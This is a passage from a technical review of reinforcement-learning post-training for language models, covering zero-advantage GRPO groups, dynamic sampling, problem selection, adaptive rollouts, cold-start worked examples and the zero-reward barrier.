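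Training the model away from failed answers may still help, though seemingly only as a supplement to learning from successes. Heckel and colleagues tested weightings that favour hard problems and give every rollout in an all-fail group a negative advantage, such as −1. On the equation puzzle, the best of these reached about 80%, against GRPO's 74%. Setting the all-fail advantages to zero in one of the weightings made training less stable and lowered the final result, though it still beat GRPO. In two other experiments, where the model began with an accuracy of 30% to 40%, the new weightings made no difference. When Llama-3.1-8B started at 1.3% on GSM8K, all-fail groups made up so much of the batch that the researchers set those groups' advantages to zero for the first 50 or 100 steps.

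### What the batch loses

A training step averages over many problems, so zero-advantage groups weaken the step without stopping it. In *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*, Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026) trained models to call software tools and found that only about 20% of the problems gave any signal, even though they had filtered one of their two datasets before training to remove problems that were too easy or too hard for the model.

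If only 20% of a batch of 512 problems have both correct and incorrect answers, about 102 problems contribute to the gradient. Averaging over a fifth as many problems makes the gradient about √5, or 2.2, times as noisy relative to its signal. If the trainer still divides by 512, the gradient is also a fifth of the size. Common optimisers such as Adam can restore its size by rescaling it, but they rescale the noise as well. *DAPO* reports that the share of all-correct groups kept rising during training, so the number of contributing problems kept falling.

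*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) compared checkpoints from two versions of GRPO and found a correlation of −0.86 between the share of problems where every answer failed and relative performance. This is weaker evidence than it seems that such problems harm training, because a worse model fails on more problems regardless of what made it worse.

If training uses a KL penalty, the penalty is the only term left in a zero-advantage group, because it does not depend on the reward, and it pulls the policy back towards the reference model. The study of sample difficulty that described the geometry problem tested this. Its researchers drew 512 rollouts per problem from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and picked out 190 MATH problems on which all 512 succeeded or all 512 failed. They then ran GRPO on these problems and compared the run with ordinary training on MATH. The group size was 8 and the KL coefficient was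 0.001. With no advantage signal, the KL penalty dominated the updates, so the training mainly held the policy in place.

The formula predicts this result, so the experiment is mainly useful as a check that the model wasn't learning from something else in the training system. It pooled the two kinds of problem, so it can't show whether they differ. Even 512 failures do not establish that p is zero, since a problem with a success rate of 0.6% would fail all 512 attempts about one time in twenty. In recipes that drop the KL penalty, as *DAPO* does, a zero-advantage group has no effect on the parameters.

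### Already learned, or not yet learned

Zero-advantage groups are equally likely at p = 0.01 and p = 0.99, but they matter much more at 0.01, where the model can gain up to 99 percentage points on the problem, compared with at most one at 0.99.

An all-pass group therefore mainly wastes computation, and such groups are often predictable. In Liu and colleagues' runs, when the model solved a problem in every rollout of one pass through the data, it did so again in the next pass more than 80% of the time for single exchanges and more than 90% for longer conversations. Trainers can skip or replace such problems with little loss. However, a small group can be all correct even when the model sometimes fails the problem. At p = 0.95, this happens in about two-thirds of groups of eight. The sample-difficulty study found that training only on problems the base model had solved eight times out of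 eight still brought small, stable gains.

When every answer in a group fails, the model has not yet learned to solve the problem, unless the verifier has rejected correct answers. Skipping the group saves the same computation but leaves the problem unlearned for now. On the hard problems used in *Max Out GRPO Signal*, ordinary GRPO solved only about 35% within 16 attempts, so most of what the model still had to learn was in groups that gave no signal.

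The smaller the success rate p, the longer the wait for a correct answer. In Rad and colleagues' equations, a success rate of exactly zero never changes, and Davis and Recht observe that no refinement of the policy gradient helps if neither the model nor the engineer can produce a correct answer. A language model gives almost every text some tiny probability, so p is rarely exactly zero. But if p is one in a billion, it would take about three billion rollouts to have a 95% chance of at least one success. In this state, called the zero-reward barrier, the policy never samples a correct answer in practice, and reinforcement learning cannot begin without outside help, such as easier problems, hints or worked examples.

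## What can trainers do about groups that carry no signal?

Many zero-advantage groups would be mixed, with both correct and wrong answers, if the policy made more attempts at the problem. *Reinforce-Ada* (Xiong, Ye and colleagues, 2025) sampled up to 256 responses to each of a set of mathematics problems. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 26.5% of the problems on a single attempt but 81.3% at least once in 256. After 400 steps of reinforcement learning, it got four out of four responses right on 35.3% of the problems, but 256 out of 256 on only 10.2%. Very large groups would therefore recover much of the missing signal, but a group of 256 takes 16 times as much compute to generate as a group of 16. Trainers have looked for ways to get mixed groups with less compute.

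### Discarding groups and drawing more

*DAPO* introduced the best-known remedy, dynamic sampling, which works as follows.

1. The trainer draws a batch of problems, samples G rollouts for each and scores them.
2. It discards every group that is all correct or all wrong and puts the mixed groups in a buffer.
3. If the buffer is not yet full, it draws more problems and repeats the first two steps.
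4. Once the buffer is full, it computes the advantages and updates the policy.

If a share s of groups has zero advantage, filling the buffer takes 1/(1 − s) times as many rollouts on average. That is about 1.5 times as many at s = 35% and five times at s = 80%.

*DAPO* trained Qwen2.5-32B with 512 problems per batch and 16 rollouts per problem, starting from plain GRPO and adding one technique at a time. The first four techniques raised the AIME 2024 score from 30% to 42%, and dynamic sampling, added last, raised it to 50%. Dynamic sampling hardly changed total training time, because the model needed fewer steps and the extra rollouts add little delay in a system that already waits for the longest responses. But AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the eight-point gain amounts to two or three problems, and it may depend on the techniques already in place.

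Lian (2025), in *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO*, found no gain from dynamic sampling. He trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on the equation puzzle Countdown, with groups of eight. Accuracy peaked around step 75, after which the run with dynamic sampling improved less than the run without it. Each step also took over 25% longer with dynamic sampling. Lian argues that dynamic sampling can remove a problem's correct responses and leave only inferior ones to compare. This explanation does not fit *DAPO*'s rule, which keeps or discards whole groups. His result is also limited to one small model and one puzzle.

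Other evidence comes from four studies that used dynamic sampling as a baseline for their own methods: Xiong and colleagues, *LEEPS* (Liang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), *Where Groups Split* (Ellison, Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) and *ThinkPrior* (Sha, Zhai and Zhao, 2026). The scores below are averages over each study's mathematics benchmarks, except in the last row, which gives MATH-500 alone.

| Study | Model | GRPO | With dynamic sampling |
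|---|---|---|---|
| Xiong and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 45.3 | 45.9 |
| Liang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 37.0 | 38.0 |
| Liang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 45.2 | 45.6 |
| Ellison and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B | 37.7 | 38.5 |
| Ellison and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | 48.1 | 48.7 |
| Sha and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 54.5 | 60.5 |

Most of the gains are a point or less, and they take extra computation. In Liang and colleagues' 1.5B run, dynamic sampling generated 1.26 million rollouts instead of 573,000 and took 10.4 hours instead of 6.8. The six-point gain in the last row comes from short runs on only 250 training problems, again with about twice as many rollouts. The researchers also had little reason to tune a method they were trying to beat.

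Dynamic sampling makes updates less noisy but, without a KL penalty, does not change their expected direction. Let q be the share of mixed groups and g their average gradient. The other groups contribute zero, so an ordinary batch has an average gradient of q × g, which points in the same direction as the g of a refilled batch. An ordinary batch 1/q times as large would also reduce the noise. Larger groups can have a similar benefit. In Xiong and colleagues' experiments, plain GRPO scored 46.1 with groups of eight, slightly more than dynamic sampling with groups of four.

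This may partly explain why *DAPO*'s gain was so large. In *Explore Data Left Behind in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025) measured the share of training problems that models always answered correctly after training with *DAPO*'s recipe. It was 8.7% for a 3-billion-parameter model, 21.3% for a 7-billion one and 74.8% for Qwen2.5-32B. With a share of 74.8%, an ordinary batch of 512 problems has at most 129 mixed groups, so refilling the batch gives at least about four times as many problems that carry signal. The models in the table are smaller, with at most 7 billion parameters.

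### Predicting which problems will give mixed groups

Dynamic sampling spends compute generating groups that it then discards. Selection methods try to avoid this by predicting, before generating any rollouts, which problems will give mixed groups.

GRESO uses past rewards to predict which problems will produce groups with no signal. If a problem's earlier groups had zero advantage, GRESO skips the problem with some probability but still tries it occasionally. In Ellison and colleagues' test on Qwen3-1.7B, this kind of selection raised the share of mixed groups from 45.8% to 53.3%, and accuracy from 37.7% to 38.2%. It can't help much until problems have a reward history. Sha and colleagues drew eight problems per step from a pool of 250, so at most 80 problems had any history after ten steps. Over those steps, 41% of GRESO's groups had zero advantage, compared with 38% for random selection.

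A selector that relies on history can also keep choosing problems that have already proved useful. Liang and colleagues found that one earlier method got many mixed groups by reusing a narrow part of the training set, while another covered more problems but got fewer mixed groups early on. Their method, LEEPS, divides each batch between getting mixed groups and covering more problems. One part consists of problems whose last group was mixed, drawn with weight a(1 − a), where a is the fraction of correct answers in that group. The other part consists of untried problems and problems whose last group was all correct or all wrong.

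For this second part, LEEPS estimates each problem's success rate by averaging the observed rates of the problems most similar to it, as measured by the model's internal activations at the end of each problem's text. It then favours seldom-tried problems with estimates near one half. During training, LEEPS adjusts the split between the two parts to keep the expected share of mixed groups near a target, such as 90%.

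Liang and colleagues trained on *DAPO*'s 17,000 problems, with 256 problems per step and eight rollouts per problem. LEEPS raised the average score on six benchmarks from 37.0 to 39.2 for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and from 45.2 to 47.5 for the 7B version. It took the same time and number of rollouts as plain GRPO, and it beat dynamic sampling with less than half as many rollouts.

ThinkPrior gets its first estimates of each problem's success rate from a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which answers every problem 16 times before training begins. Because these results come from a different model, Sha and colleagues give them the weight of about four observations and update the estimates with the policy's own results during training. A problem's score is the probability of a mixed group, averaged over the uncertainty about the success rate. For groups of eight, a problem that the small model solved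 eight times out of 16 starts with a score of about 0.89, while one it never solved starts at about 0.001.

This start reduced waste but did not clearly improve the final model. Over 16 runs of each method, ThinkPrior had 55% fewer zero-advantage groups in the first ten steps than the same method without the prior. The difference in MATH-500 accuracy was 0.7 points, which could easily be due to chance. Combined with dynamic sampling, ThinkPrior cut the number of rollouts from 8,256 to 7,381 at equal accuracy. Building the prior took 4,000 responses from the smaller model, so the saving depends on how much less compute that model uses and how many training runs share the estimates.

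Today's success rate says little about where a problem is heading. Ellison and colleagues therefore first train a copy of the model on 512 problems for six passes through the data. They then measure every problem's success rate before and after this trial, with four rollouts each time. Their score is

(chance of a mixed group at the later rate) × (fall in the chance of an all-fail group)

With groups of eight, a problem whose accuracy rises from 5% to 20% scores 0.41, while one that goes from 55% to 92% scores 0.001 despite the larger gain. The score thus favours problems that are just becoming solvable. On Qwen3-1.7B, using the score raised the share of mixed groups to 60.7% and accuracy from 37.7% to 39.5%, or to 40.1% when combined with dynamic sampling. The trial and the measurements used 14.7% as many rollouts as the main run.

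All these methods avoid both all-fail and all-pass groups, but they do not extract anything from either.

### Spending more rollouts on hard problems

Another option is to keep sampling attempts at the same problem until one succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, this takes 1/p attempts on average, so harder problems automatically get more attempts.

Xiong and colleagues' best-performing variant samples responses to each problem in rounds, stopping once it has enough correct and enough wrong answers, or after 32 responses. It then keeps four responses for the update, two correct and two wrong where possible, but computes the baseline from all the responses sampled. On a problem with a success rate of 1%, 32 attempts have a 27% chance of including a success, compared with 4% for an ordinary group of four. The rule also helps on easy problems, where the extra samples are more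 likely to include a rare mistake.

The theory behind this method also amplifies rare successes. Instead of the average of p, Xiong and colleagues consider the average of log p. Its gradient is

gradient of log p = (gradient of p) / p = average gradient of log π(y | x) over correct responses

The factor of p that makes hard problems so slow to learn is gone, but the trainer still needs correct responses to compute this average, and each takes 1/p attempts to find. Hard problems therefore need more sampling instead of more updates. When Xiong and colleagues gave each problem a number of rollouts proportional to 1/p, hard problems took up so much of the sampling that the average reward per rollout eventually fell. They preferred to split the correction between sampling and updates, with rollouts proportional to 1/√p and a weight of 1/√p on the update.

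On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the variant that looks for both kinds of answer scored 47.6, against 45.3 for GRPO with groups of four, but each step took 2.8 times as long. GRPO with groups of 16 scored 47.3, so the method's main benefit is reaching this level with roughly as many rollouts as GRPO uses with groups of eight to ten. Three other models gained between 1.1 and 1.3 points. When the training set contained only problems that the base model had solved once or twice in 16 attempts, the advantage over GRPO grew to 3.6 points for the 1.5B model and 2.6 for the 7B model.

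*Train Less, Learn More* starts with eight rollouts per problem. If all eight fail, the trainer adds two at a time until one succeeds or the shared budget runs out. If one succeeds, it keeps one correct and one wrong response. For problems where some but fewer than half of the rollouts succeed, it keeps every correct response and an equal number of wrong ones.

Balancing a group in this way also amplifies rare successes, including lucky guesses. GRPO's weight of √(m(1 − m)) is 0.24 for a group with one success in 16 rollouts, but 0.5 for a balanced group of one correct and one wrong rollout. That is the same weight as for a problem that the policy solves half the time.

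The adaptive method used as much computation to generate rollouts as GRPO with groups of 16, but its updates used only 4.6 rollouts per problem on average, which cut total computation by about 48%. Reducing GRPO's group size to eight saved a similar amount but lowered the 1.5B model's accuracy to 32.1%, compared with 34.5% for the adaptive method.

The paper's correlation of −0.86 between the share of all-fail problems and relative performance may simply mean that weaker models fail more often, and these results fit that reading. The adaptive method reduced the share of all-fail problems from 33.6% to 26.1% in the 1.5B model and from 24.4% to 17.8% in the 7B model. If those problems were what held the models back, accuracy should have risen a lot. It rose by 0.5 points in the 1.5B model, which could easily be chance, and by 1.1 points in the 7B model, a borderline result.

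### Does filtering favour problems of middling difficulty?

Xiong and colleagues object that dynamic sampling discards most groups from very hard and very easy problems, and so steers training towards a narrow range of difficulty in between. This describes the batch correctly, but plain GRPO has the same bias because it also learns nothing from the discarded groups. The expected update points in the same direction with or without them.

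Their own measurements mostly agree. They tested trained models on 5,000 of the hard training problems, sorted by how often the base model solved them in 16 attempts.

| Base model's success rate | Problems | GRPO | Dynamic sampling | Adaptive sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 984 | 34.1% | 34.9% | 36.7% |
| Up to 20% | 3,082 | 46.4% | 46.5% | 48.3% |
| 20% to 50% | 870 | 65.0% | 65.2% | 65.8% |
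| Over 50% | 63 | 68.7% | 55.8% | 71.5% |

Dynamic sampling did no worse than GRPO on the hardest problems but much worse on the easiest, where its accuracy fell 5.7 points below the base model's. Xiong and colleagues suspect this is because it discards all-pass groups. But GRPO improved on the easiest problems without learning from such groups, and there are only 63 of these problems, so the drop is weak support for the objection. A zero in the first row seems to mean a low success rate, not an impossible problem, because the training set included only problems with one or two successes in 16 earlier attempts.

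The objection is stronger against methods that choose problems by difficulty. LEEPS weights problems by a(1 − a), so a problem solved four times out of eight is 2.3 times as likely to enter the batch as one solved once. Some developers filter even more strictly before training starts. According to Xiong and colleagues, the Qwen2.5-Math team kept only problems that the model solved between two and five times out of eight.

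Preferring problems of medium difficulty seems to raise average benchmark scores. Liang and colleagues found that LEEPS selected more problems with success rates between 30% and 70% than dynamic sampling did, and suggest that this partly explains its higher scores. When Xiong and colleagues trained the 1.5B model only on hard problems, GRPO's score fell from 45.3 to 41.9 and their own method's from 47.6 to 45.5. But if the goal is to solve problems that the model now almost never solves, a selector that favors medium difficulty delays the successes that matter most.

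### Getting a signal from all-fail and all-pass groups

The remaining methods change the advantages or the sampling so that these groups produce a signal. The simplest adds an imaginary response to the group before computing the mean and standard deviation. N-GRPO, which Xiong and colleagues list among earlier remedies, adds one with the maximum reward. Sixteen failures and one imaginary success have a mean of 1/17 and a standard deviation of 4/17, so each real failure gets an advantage of −0.25. This works only for all-fail groups, because adding another success to an all-correct group leaves every advantage at zero.

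Liu and colleagues tested the reverse, adding an imaginary failure to all-pass groups, which gives each of 16 correct responses an advantage of +0.25. Adding this to *DAPO*'s recipe raised Qwen2.5-3B's average score on four mathematics benchmarks from 30.7 to 32.1. The 7B model's score barely changed (41.7 against 41.8). Liu and colleagues warn that all-pass groups can come to dominate training as the model improves, leaving it with little negative feedback.

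*Train Less, Learn More* gets a signal from both all-wrong and all-correct groups by estimating the success rate as if the policy had made two more attempts, one correct and one wrong. Eight failures then give an estimate of 0.1 instead of 0, and eight successes give 0.9 instead of 1. With these estimates as the baseline, failures get small negative advantages and successes small positive ones. Adding this to plain GRPO raised the 1.5B model's average accuracy from 31.8% to 32.2% and its pass@8 from 58.0% to 59.4%.

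RL-ZVP also covers both cases. As Xiong and colleagues summarise it, the method sets advantages using entropy, a measure of how spread out the policy's choices are, when all the rewards in a group are the same. Entropy can distinguish tokens where the policy was uncertain from those where it was confident. It can't show whether a different choice would have led to a correct answer, so the policy still has no example of success to learn from in an all-fail group.

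Liu and colleagues' main method, ERPO, tries to produce real mistakes on problems that the model usually solves. It raises the sampling temperature, a setting that flattens the probabilities from which the software draws each token. The temperature for a problem is

T = min(1.0 + step × H, maximum)

where H counts how often the problem has already given an all-pass group. For Qwen2.5-7B the step was 0.05 and the maximum 1.4. More mistakes do appear at higher temperatures. For Qwen2.5-32B after training, the share of all-pass problems fell from 74.8% at a temperature of 1.0 to 34.8% at 1.2.

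Liu and colleagues trained on *DAPO*'s problems with 16 rollouts each and used *DAPO*'s full recipe as the baseline. ERPO raised the average score from 30.7 to 31.9 for the 3B model and from 41.8 to 42.8 for the 7B model. It doesn't help with all-fail groups, because it raises the temperature for a problem only after all the rollouts in its group are correct. The higher temperature may also cause some mistakes that the model would seldom make in normal use. The cap on the temperature limits how far the rollouts differ from the policy's ordinary responses.

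### Problems that stay at zero

None of these methods supplies a correct answer when the policy is at the zero-reward barrier on a problem. Dynamic sampling discards such a problem every time, and Ellison and colleagues' score for it is close to zero unless the trial run makes the problem easier.

Even the adaptive methods leave many problems without a signal or exclude them from the start. In *Train Less, Learn More*, the 7B model still had no correct rollout on 17.8% of problems, despite the extra attempts. Before training, Xiong and colleagues removed every problem that the base model failed in all 16 attempts.

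## Why do many training runs begin with worked examples?

Researchers use "cold start" both for the worked examples that precede reinforcement learning (cold-start data) and for the problem of starting reinforcement learning with a policy that almost never succeeds. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes a run with this problem, whose reward stayed at exactly 0.000 for 156 steps because the base model could not do the task. Worked examples can solve this problem, but developers also use them for other reasons. DeepSeek used them mainly to make its model's reasoning readable.

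### DeepSeek-R1's pipeline

*DeepSeek-R1* describes four stages of training after pre-training.

1. DeepSeek fine-tuned the base model on thousands of long worked examples.
2. It ran reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, with the extra reward for keeping to one language.
3. It drew several responses to each problem from the resulting model and kept only the correct ones, a procedure called rejection sampling. This produced about 600,000 reasoning examples. DeepSeek added about 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing and translation, and fine-tuned again.
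4. It ran a second round of reinforcement learning, which also rewarded helpfulness and harmlessness.

The examples for the first stage came from R1-Zero, which DeepSeek had trained without worked examples. According to the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the researchers sampled several R1-Zero responses to each of thousands of problems and kept those with a correct answer and a readable format. They used an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, to tidy the reasoning, translate it into the language of the question and write a summary. Human annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a conversational style, a language model rewrote more examples in the same style, and annotators checked the results.

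DeepSeek calls its motive for starting with worked examples "primarily product-driven". Users found reasoning in the first person more engaging, but R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid the first person. It also mixed languages. DeepSeek warns that the livelier style is a result of DeepSeek's own engineering and may lead users to trust the model more than they should.

DeepSeek's pipeline is weak evidence that a model needs worked examples to obtain reward, because R1-Zero had already learned without them. DeepSeek could make the examples only because R1-Zero had learned this way. The scores after each stage even suggest that the examples hurt performance.

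| Model | AIME 2024 | CNMO 2024 | LiveCodeBench | IF-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, for comparison | 77.9 | 88.1 | 50.0 | 46.6 |
| After the first examples | 59.0 | 58.0 | 57.5 | 71.7 |
| After the first reinforcement learning | 74.0 | 73.9 | 63.5 | 72.0 |
| After the second fine-tuning | 78.1 | 77.3 | 64.6 | 78.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8 | 78.8 | 65.9 | 83.3 |

Training on a few thousand examples raised the base model's AIME score from 15.6% to 59.0%. That was still far below R1-Zero's score, and DeepSeek attributes the gap to the small number of examples. Later stages closed the gap on AIME but not on CNMO, a Chinese high-school olympiad. Scores for programming (LiveCodeBench) and instruction-following (IF-Eval) were higher than R1-Zero's from the first stage on.

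### Base models that fail without help

The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* reports that in DeepSeek's early experiments, base models with 7 and 16 billion parameters consistently failed to improve on AIME. Their responses became repetitive as they grew longer. Models with 32, 230 and 671 billion parameters did improve, and DeepSeek recommends large base models for anyone who wants to start without examples.

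Size can't be the whole explanation. In the same supplement, Qwen2-Math-7B scored 22.3% on AIME 2024 after about 10,000 updates without cold-start data, while the ordinary instruction-tuned version of that model scored 7.9%. Qwen2-Math-7B was already specialised in mathematics, so it probably produced more correct answers from the start.

The text a model was trained on before reinforcement learning seems to matter more. *OctoThinker* (Wang, Zhou et al., 2025) applied the same reinforcement learning to two base models of equal size, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. Qwen improved on every benchmark tracked, while Llama gained little and got worse on GSM8K. Llama's responses typically opened with an empty answer box and then repeated themselves up to the 4,096-token limit.

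A more direct measure is how often the base model already succeeds. *Training LLMs for EHR-Based Reasoning Tasks via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) measured a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's pass@12 before training on each category of medical calculation. Those scores explained 91% of the variation in how much each category gained from reinforcement learning. On drug dosages, fine-tuning on about 2,000 worked examples before reinforcement learning raised accuracy by more than 70 points over the base model.

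### A 14-billion-parameter model on repository bugs

Verma documents a failure on a much harder task. Verma trained a 14-billion-parameter model on about 280 problems from SWE-bench, a collection of real bugs from GitHub projects. The model issued commands in a sealed container and earned a reward only if the project's tests passed. Within about 30 steps, entropy fell from 0.42 to 0.03 and responses shrank to about four tokens.

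Verma then revised the setup five times. The changes included a KL penalty, a lower learning rate and partial rewards for things like running commands and producing an edit. The final version stayed stable until Verma stopped it at step 146, but the model wasn't learning. The average reward was 0.196 at step 16 and 0.181 at the end, and only about 5% of rollouts passed any test. The partial rewards had produced differences within groups, but they rewarded activity more than repairs.

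If every bug had a success rate of 5%, about a third of groups of eight would contain both successes and failures, which is enough to learn from. Here the highest rewards kept coming from the same few bugs, which suggests the rate on most of the others was close to zero. Passing any test is also easier than fixing the bug. Verma concluded that the model solved too few bugs for reinforcement learning to work, and switched to a method in which a stronger model gives feedback on every token. The small training set and the misdirected partial rewards may also have contributed, so the case doesn't show what a 14-billion-parameter model could do in a better setup.

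Research agents that search the web also have few early successes to learn from. *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025), a survey, cites an experiment with the web agent WebSailor in which a version trained first on a modest set of examples performed far better than one trained by reinforcement learning alone. But in about half the papers surveyed, training starts without examples, and the survey treats the right amount as an open question.

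### What the examples change

Worked examples can raise the success rate p on problems where almost every group of attempts fails, because imitation does not slow down when p is small. If they raise p from 0.1% to 5%, the share of groups of 16 that contain both successes and failures rises from 1.6% to 56%, and training can continue with reinforcement learning.

Sometimes the model mainly lacks the right format. In *Cell-o1* (2025), which trains models to identify cell types, a model with only pre-training made no real progress. Its malformed answers and wrong labels earned zero or negative rewards until the researchers fine-tuned it on examples from a stronger model. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) instead fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base on 2,000 of its own filtered responses, because the model had mixed languages and written irrelevant text early in training. A model's own responses can make its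 good habits more frequent, but they cannot supply knowledge it lacks, unlike the dosage examples, which apparently did.

Worked examples can also help a training run even when they lower the model's accuracy at first. *Teaching Language Models to Think in Code* (2026) used them to teach a 4-billion-parameter model to reason by writing programs. The model's average score fell from 62.9% to 48.1% after this fine-tuning, but reinforcement learning then raised it by 29.9 points, to about 78%.

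### When imitation goes too far

A drawback of imitation is that it makes the policy's responses to a problem more alike. Each pass through the examples, called an epoch, moves more probability onto the solutions in the data and away from alternatives, which lowers entropy. A policy that gives nearly the same response every time has a success rate near 0 or 1 on each problem, so nearly all its groups contain only correct or only incorrect responses, even if its average accuracy is good.

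Aphale and Liu (2026), in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, tested how much this matters. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-3B on solutions to 5,000 programming problems and saved the model at five points between 1.0 and 5.8 epochs. They then trained each saved version with GRPO for 400 steps, using groups of eight. The figures below are averages over three runs.

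| Epochs of fine-tuning | Entropy before | Pass@1 before | Peak pass@10 during GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.227 | 15.1% | 80.6% |
| 1.9 | 0.163 | 16.3% | 75.0% |
| 2.9 | 0.156 | 15.9% | 67.1% |
| 3.8 | 0.171 | 17.3% | 60.8% |
| 5.8 | 0.120 | 18.7% | 48.1% |

The version with the highest pass@1 before reinforcement learning performed worst during it. In one run from 5.8 epochs, pass@1 had dropped to 2% by step 200. At that rate, an estimated 85% of groups of eight have zero advantage, according to the formula and assuming all problems are equally hard. Unequal difficulty would raise that share for the same average pass@1. Zero-advantage groups don't change the policy, so they help explain why the run didn't recover fully, but not why it declined.

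DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B went through the same procedure without collapsing. Its four versions had a pass@1 between 35% and 41% before reinforcement learning, and all improved slightly. Aphale and Liu calculate that most groups provide no learning signal when the success rate falls below 8.3% with groups of eight, or 4.2% with groups of 16, so this model started well above both thresholds.

The size of the damage is uncertain. In a second evaluation, with 128 samples per problem instead of 20, pass@10 after reinforcement learning was 59.7% for the 1.0-epoch Qwen model and 55.3% for the 5.8-epoch one, a much smaller gap than in the first evaluation. The 1.9-epoch model did best, at 64.3%, and all five Qwen versions ended lower than they started. Higher entropy alone does not fix the problem. Label smoothing, which spreads some probability evenly over the whole vocabulary, raised the 5.8-epoch model's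 initial pass@1 to 60%, but its peak pass@10 during GRPO was only 21.4%.

Larger studies have also found that the score after fine-tuning poorly predicts the final result. For *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters on mathematics. In their tests on Llama-3-8B, the score before reinforcement learning explained only 43% of the variation in the score after it. For a Mistral model, fine-tuning scores kept rising for four epochs, but the final result levelled off after two. Short examples raised fine-tuning scores quickly but led to worse final results than examples of varied length.

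Pass@k at large k and the loss on held-out examples predicted the final result better, but even pass@k can fail to predict it. In Aphale and Liu's experiment, pass@64 before reinforcement learning was between 89.7% and 93.2% for all five Qwen versions, although their later results differed widely.

Using no examples can also be worse than fine-tuning on them for too long. *From SFT to RL* (2026) trained models to find security flaws in code. GRPO scored 9.1% lower after five epochs of fine-tuning than after three, but GRPO without examples did much worse than GRPO after any amount of fine-tuning.

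### How much success does a run need at the start?

No single success rate separates runs that work from runs that fail. Heckel and colleagues trained a model on equation puzzles that started at 2.5% and learned well, whereas the repository-bug run stalled with 5% of rollouts passing a test. An average success rate does not show whether successes are spread over many problems or confined to a few, or whether the easier problems teach anything useful for the harder ones.

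Some base models need no examples. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to checkpoints saved partway through pre-training and found that checkpoints with higher pass@k before reinforcement learning generally had higher pass@k after it. For Qwen3-4B-Base, Kang and colleagues found that more epochs of fine-tuning raised the score before reinforcement learning but lowered the score after it. A model that already succeeds fairly often may gain little from imitating examples, and its answers may become less varied.

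A weaker model may need more than a few thousand examples. Mid-training, a stage between pre-training and fine-tuning, continues pre-training on billions of tokens of selected text. Wang and colleagues gave Llama models 200 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text, followed by 20 billion that included worked reasoning. After reinforcement learning, these models matched Qwen2.5 models of the same size. The quality of the text mattered, since one mathematical collection helped a lot and another very little. Long reasoning examples improved the results but caused sudden drops in accuracy during reinforcement learning.

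The benefit depends on what the base model has already learned. In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026), supervised mid-training on ordinary text lowered Qwen3-8B-Base's average accuracy from 35.7% to 28.0%, and mid-training on text with added reasoning lowered it to 25.4%. A further stage of reinforcement learning brought it to 36.6%, only 0.9 points above the base model. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) found that a mid-trained model kept a two-point lead on SWE-bench through 20 steps of GRPO, too few to show whether it would also learn more.

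In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) controlled all the training data by training 100-million-parameter models from scratch on artificial word problems. Most of the problems were set in one context, such as a zoo. They varied the share of pre-training made up of very simple problems in a second context, such as a school, and ran reinforcement learning on both contexts. When that share was 0% or 0.1%, reinforcement learning failed to transfer the models' problem-solving skill to the second context. When it was 1%, the models learned to solve even problems ten times as long as the ones they had seen in that context.

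In another experiment with the same total compute, mid-training followed by reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems. The models were tiny and the problems artificial, so the 1% figure may not carry over to real training. Zhang and colleagues advise trainers to choose problems that the model fails on a single attempt but solves at least once in many attempts. This rule excludes every problem at the zero-reward barrier.

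## Can easier problems or hints help when the model never succeeds?

*What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (Prakash and Buvanesh, 2025) studies the zero-reward barrier without worked examples, using a puzzle that the model never solved. The puzzle uses a star graph, in which several chains of numbered points branch out from one centre. The prompt lists every pair of connected points and names the centre and the far end of one branch. The model reasons in text and then gives the path between these two points, earning a reward of 1 only if the whole path is correct.

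A graph's difficulty depends on the number of branches and the number of points on each branch's path. A Degree-10-Path-10 graph has ten branches with ten points each. The model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, solved about 20% of Degree-3-Path-3 graphs before training but never sampled a correct answer on Degree-10-Path-10. The puzzle requires no facts beyond the prompt, so the model can't have failed because it didn't know a theorem.

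### Why denser rewards did not help

Prakash and Buvanesh trained the model on Degree-10-Path-10 graphs with four methods, and all four ended with a success rate of zero. One was GRPO without the division by the standard deviation, and a model trained this way learns nothing when every rollout fails. The other three, VinePPO, Rewarding Progress and Best-of-N fine-tuning, should work better with sparse rewards.

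VinePPO gives each step of a response its own advantage. The policy completes the response three times from just before the step and three times from just after it, and the advantage is the difference between the two average rewards. If all six completions fail, the advantage is zero. The extra completions made each iteration about five times slower, so the researchers ran these experiments about five times longer, but they still did not succeed.

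Rewarding Progress computes the same difference, but a separate model, the prover, writes the completions. The standard prover never succeeded either. Prakash and Buvanesh then tried two provers they had already trained on easier graphs, one of them with hard graphs mixed in. These provers solved about 65% and 85% of the hard graphs. With them, 50% to 60% of the step advantages were nonzero, but the policy still failed, and its responses often degenerated into repeated characters. The researchers suspect that the steps that helped the prover were of little use to the policy.

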